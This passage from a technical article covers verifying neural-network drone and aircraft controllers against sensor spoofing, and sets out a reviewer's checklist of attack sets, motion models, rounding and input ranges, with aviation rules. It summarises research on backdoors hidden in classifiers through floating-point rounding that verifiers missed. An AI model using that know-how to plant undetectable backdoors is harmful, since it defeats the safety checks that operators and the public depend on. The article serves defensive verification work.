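These repairs do not reduce the measured reward, but all three systems have at most four state variables, and Kresse and colleagues name larger systems as the main challenge. They also assume accurate sensor readings. If an attacker falsified them, a state near the edge of a cell might receive the neighboring cell's command, and the verifier would have to allow for several possible commands.

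### Letting the structure carry the proof

An engineer can avoid bounding a large network if the design limits how the network can affect the aircraft. The network of Pries and Ryll, for example, only adds a correction to a stabilising conventional controller, and their proof relies on contraction. A system is contracting if any two flights with the same inputs grow closer together at a steady rate:

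|xₜ − x′ₜ| ≤ βαᵗ|x₀ − x′₀|, with α below 1.

For the one-axis drone, α is 0.9 and β is 1, because each command shrinks the gap between two such flights by 10 percent.

In this design, a model predicts the drone's next state from its current state and command. The network receives the planned path and the difference between the predicted and actual next states. If the model is accurate, this difference contains only the outside disturbance, so the network's correction acts like another bounded disturbance on a stable system.

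The one-axis drone shows how the idea could extend to false readings. Let the controller predict each reading from the last reading and command. The difference is

y⁺ − (y + 0.1u) = 0.1w + δ⁺ − δ.

The drone's position cancels out, so the difference can never exceed 0.02 + 0.6 = 0.62 m. Suppose the network corrects u = −y by at most g times the largest difference. The long-run deviation is then at most 0.5 + 0.62g metres, which keeps the drone within 2 m for any g up to 2.4. This holds for a network of any depth, including one with memory, and no verifier has to examine its units.

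The cancellation is exact here because the model is linear and accurate. A quadrotor's motion is nonlinear, so the effect of a false reading on the prediction would also depend on the drone's state. The proof by Pries and Ryll does not cover this case. Errors in the drone model make the difference depend on the command, which creates a feedback loop through the network. To keep that loop stable, engineers have to limit how steeply the network responds.

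The theorem shows that the tracking error stays bounded but gives no figure for the bound, so it cannot by itself show that a drone will miss a wall. In simulation, Pries and Ryll applied a sideways force of 15 newtons, about twice the drone's weight, on 30 flight paths. Their drone crashed on 3 percent, compared with 7 percent for a similar conventional controller without the network and 27 percent for model predictive control, which plans ahead by solving an optimisation problem at every step. The crashes are consistent with the theorem, which assumes that the conventional controller keeps the drone stable. That assumption can fail when the motors reach their limits.

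The network has 256 units and 32 internal memory values, yet this structure reduced performance only slightly in the tests. On three paths within the motors' limits, its average position error was between 0.15 and 0.20 m, similar to that of two conventional controllers. On three paths that demanded more than the motors could deliver, one of these, model predictive control, was more accurate on two, but it took about five times as long to compute each command. A real quadrotor also followed a racing path in strong wind more accurately with the network than with either conventional controller. That flight used accurate position measurements, so it did not test false readings. Pries and Ryll compared flight performance only with these two controllers, so their tests did not measure how much slower the design would be than a racing policy such as Swift's.

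## Checking a claimed guarantee before relying on it

Even if a supplier correctly proves that a controller is "safe under sensor attack", the claim may be false for the actual aircraft, because the proof covers only the attacks, motion model, network file and range of readings that the engineers put into it. A reviewer can check each of these without redoing the mathematics.

### The attack set

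The first question is who measured ε and in what units. Engineers often scale a network's inputs to between 0 and 1, so ε = 0.01 could mean 2 m for a position that ranges over 200 m and 3.6 degrees for a heading that ranges over 360 degrees.

A sensor's data sheet is a poor source for ε because it describes ordinary errors, not those an attacker causes. Suppose the data sheet gives an accuracy of 0.3 m for 95 percent of readings, and the sensor reports ten times a second. On average, one reading every two seconds will be off by more than 0.3 m even without an attack.

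Another warning sign is an ε equal to the largest value the verifier could prove. The reviewer should ask separately for the largest error the expected attackers can cause and the largest error at which the proof still holds. For the one-axis drone, the proof holds up to an error of 1.8 m. If an attacker can spoof the sensor outright, the error they can cause has no limit, so the claim has to specify how many sensors the attacker controls rather than a maximum error.

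### The motion model

Leaving a single effect out of the model can reverse the result. Suppose a team replaces the one-axis drone's rule with a steeper one, u = −10y. In the original model this looks like an improvement, because the long-run worst deviation falls from 0.5 m to 0.32 m. The table adds one realistic effect at a time, with the drone starting at 1 m.

| Change to the model | What can happen |
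|---|---|
| None | the drone is within 0.32 m after one step |
| Each reading is 0.1 seconds old | under attack, the drone passes 2 m within half a second |
| Four commands a second instead of ten | the drone goes from 1 m to −1.5 m to 2.25 m, even with true readings and no wind |
| Top speed of 0.1 m/s | a steady wind carries the drone past 2 m in just over ten seconds |

An analysis that treats control as continuous would give 0.32 m at any command rate, so it would miss the failure at four commands a second.

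The opposite error is also possible. The competition pendulum's controller passed with held commands but failed with continuous control. Sasaki and colleagues report a continuous simulation in which a pendulum that starts at the largest permitted angle and speed misses the half-second deadline for entering its required range.

Reviewers should also ask for the verifier's own output, because summaries can contain mistakes. In the same competition report, the results table lists a violation for immrax on a problem about turning a rigid body, but the text says that immrax proved the property.

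The reviewer can look for effects missing from the model by comparing it with the flight logs and the operating manual. The comparison should use the longest recorded delay, not the average, and the strongest permitted wind. The proof should also cover the motion between commands. If the claim relies on a safety filter, the supplier should explain what happens when the filter has no solution. If it relies on generated images, the supplier should show how much they differ from real ones.

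### The network on the aircraft

Most verifiers treat arithmetic as exact, but computers round after each operation. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, it gives 1. The order of operations matters too, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in both formats.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used floating-point errors to refute a verifier's results. They adjusted an image's brightness until the verifier could only just prove that no change within a small set limit would alter the network's answer. They then found a change within that limit that did alter the answer when the network ran on ordinary software.

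Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used rounding to hide a backdoor. They added units to a digit classifier that compute sums like the one above and change the network's answers when the result shows that it is running in a particular number format. One version classified 98.11 percent of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic but 0.11 percent in 32-bit arithmetic. Each of the ten verifier set-ups they tried, several based on CROWN, missed a backdoor of this kind.

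Other versions reacted to the order in which numbers were added. One of them failed on a graphics processor when it received images one at a time, but worked normally when it received ten at once. All the verifiers caught that version. They all missed the hardest one, but its backdoor never activated in the eight environments tested.

These attackers designed the network themselves. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, also examined normally trained image classifiers, using a certifier that another team had formally verified for exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, he found false certificates only for image changes of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, whereas the standard tests allow changes of 0.141 to 0.3. In 16-bit arithmetic, the range was 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³. He found no false certificates for ordinary test images when the allowed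 changes were the standard size.

Murray then altered the digit classifier by adding a million to every unit in its last hidden layer and cancelling the effect in the next layer. Its accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent. The certifier still issued certificates for 9,549 test images at the standard size, but 24 of those certificates were false. A similar change to a classifier of colour photographs made at least 7.9 percent of its certificates false.

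Rounding is therefore a much greater concern when the network comes from a supplier the reviewer doesn't trust. For a policy trained in-house, an ordinary safety margin may be enough. On the one-axis drone, a rounding error of up to r m/s in every command adds at most r metres to the long-run deviation, so an error of a millionth of a metre per second is harmless. Converting a network to 8-bit numbers can change its commands far more, so the verifier should check the converted network.

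Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) contains 26 networks trained with 206 planted counterexamples that common search methods miss, and it exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues penalised three of the 13 tools even on the long-established ACAS Xu problems, including one tool 46 times.

The reviewer should compare the checksums (short codes calculated from a file's contents) of the verified network and the network on the aircraft, and do the same for the software that scales the readings. The reviewer should also repeat the proof with a second verification tool, although two tools that both assume exact arithmetic can make the same mistake.

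It also helps to know the margin by which the property holds. In the 2026 competition, a counterexample that satisfied the conditions only within a tolerance of 0.0001 could not overturn another tool's proof, because rounding might make it appear on one computer and not on another.

A verifier can properly account for rounding in two ways. Szász and colleagues suggest that it use the aircraft computer's exact number format, rounding rules and order of operations, which works only if the computer always performs operations in the same order. Murray instead adds a proven limit on the rounding error. He used a proof assistant to check the theory, but not the program that applies it.

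### The range of readings

A box with a separate range for each sensor can include impossible combinations of readings. Cong Liu of Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, notes in *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace* that aircraft sensor readings are often strongly correlated, and that counterexamples outside real operating conditions are meaningless for certification.

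For example, if two altimeters each read from 0 to 1,000 m and never differ by more than 10 m, possible pairs of readings fill only 2 percent of the box. Liu proposes using the convex hull of the data instead of the box. The convex hull is the smallest region without dents that contains every recorded point, and current verifiers can handle such regions directly.

*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) notes that a hull scales poorly to many inputs and that new data inside it do not change the measure, so it can hide gaps. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, use physical limits and known dependencies between quantities to exclude impossible combinations.

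An attacker, however, may send a combination of readings that never occurs naturally. If the attacker can shift one altimeter by 50 m, the two can differ by up to 60 m, and the possible pairs fill about 12 percent of the box. A proof that covers only recorded combinations would leave out the attack, so engineers should first work out which true readings can occur together and then widen that region to include whatever the attacker could change them to.

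Some counterexamples are harmless even when the input is possible. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, studied images that α,β-CROWN reported as errors. Some altered digits really did look like the digit the network chose, so a person would not call the answer wrong. The researchers checked the counterexamples for two networks by hand. By their counts, about 11 percent were false alarms for handwritten digits and 6 percent for colour photographs. (The paper gives 12.86 percent for the digits, which doesn't match its own counts.)

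These percentages come from image classifiers and may not apply to flight controllers. But false alarms give engineers a reason to shrink the input region until the proof succeeds. If the region changed after a failed verification, the reviewer should ask for a physical reason for every combination of inputs removed.

### What aviation authorities ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone furthest towards detailed rules. In November 2025, it proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act, so a supplier who cites that document is citing a proposal. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports a three-month consultation and a second proposal planned for 2026.

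EASA's approach centres on the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the network may operate. Developers must show that their data cover the whole domain and follow the expected distribution of conditions. In a 2026 summary of its framework, EASA also lists robustness testing, performance monitoring and configuration control (tracking exactly which version is in use). Formal methods are one possible means of compliance, both during training and when checking the finished network.

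EASA and Collins tried this in a 2023 project on a network that predicts when aircraft parts will wear out. Collins networks for the same task now appear in the neural-network verification competition, where seven tools settled all 62 problems in 2026. These networks do not control an aircraft, so the results do not cover closed-loop behavior.

Meeting these data requirements does not show that a controller can withstand an attack, because an attacker does not follow the expected distribution. EASA's machine-learning guidance covers information security and safety assessment in separate sections. EASA also lists Part-IS, a regulation on managing information-security risks, among the rules related to its AI rulemaking. The reviewer may therefore need to check that the safety proof uses the same list of attacks as the security assessment.

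The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published the first version of its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. The roadmap separates systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn. It is a plan for developing assurance methods, so it doesn't require formal proof or specify an attack size that a controller must withstand. According to *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the FAA considers the characteristics of the training data necessary for verification.

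SAE International and EUROCAE are preparing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for developing and certifying aviation products that use machine learning. It is a process standard, so a supplier's statement that it followed a draft would not show whether ε is large enough. For conventional aircraft software, a supplement, DO-333, already lets developers replace some tests with formal analysis if they justify the method's soundness. A separate process standard, DO-326A/ED-202A, covers aircraft security.

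### Reviewing an invented claim

Suppose a supplier claims that its inspection drone never comes within 1 m of a structure, for any position error of up to 0.3 m. The drone flies at up to 5 m/s, and α,β-CROWN has verified an invariant set for its policy. The reviewer finds the following:

| Check | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack size | 0.3 m is the position sensor's 95 percent accuracy, from its data sheet | fails |
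| Spoofing | one satellite receiver is the only source of position | fails |
| Wind and motor limits | the model matches the manual and the motor tests | passes |
| Sampling | the model holds each command for 0.02 seconds, as the drone does, and the proof covers the motion in between | passes |
| Delay | the model has none, but the logs show up to 0.06 seconds | fails |
| Network | the verified file uses 32-bit numbers, but the drone runs an 8-bit version | fails |
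| Range of readings | the proof covers every state in the invariant set, with readings widened by 0.3 m | passes |
| Verifier | a second tool repeated the proof | passes |

The delay can add as much position error as the attack. The drone can move 0.3 m in 0.06 seconds, so a position reading that was wrong by 0.3 m when the sensor took it can be wrong by 0.6 m when the motors respond. The supplier says the proof still holds for errors of up to 0.45 m, which does not cover an error of 0.6 m.

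The supplier could add the delay to the model, verify the 8-bit network and replace the data-sheet figure with a measured limit on the error. If the new proof succeeded, the claim would hold for bounded errors, but an attacker with a radio transmitter could still move the reported position by any amount. To cover that attack, the drone would need other position sensors that the transmitter cannot affect, and another proof that uses them. Until then, the operator should not rely on this claim to fly near a structure where someone might send false satellite signals.
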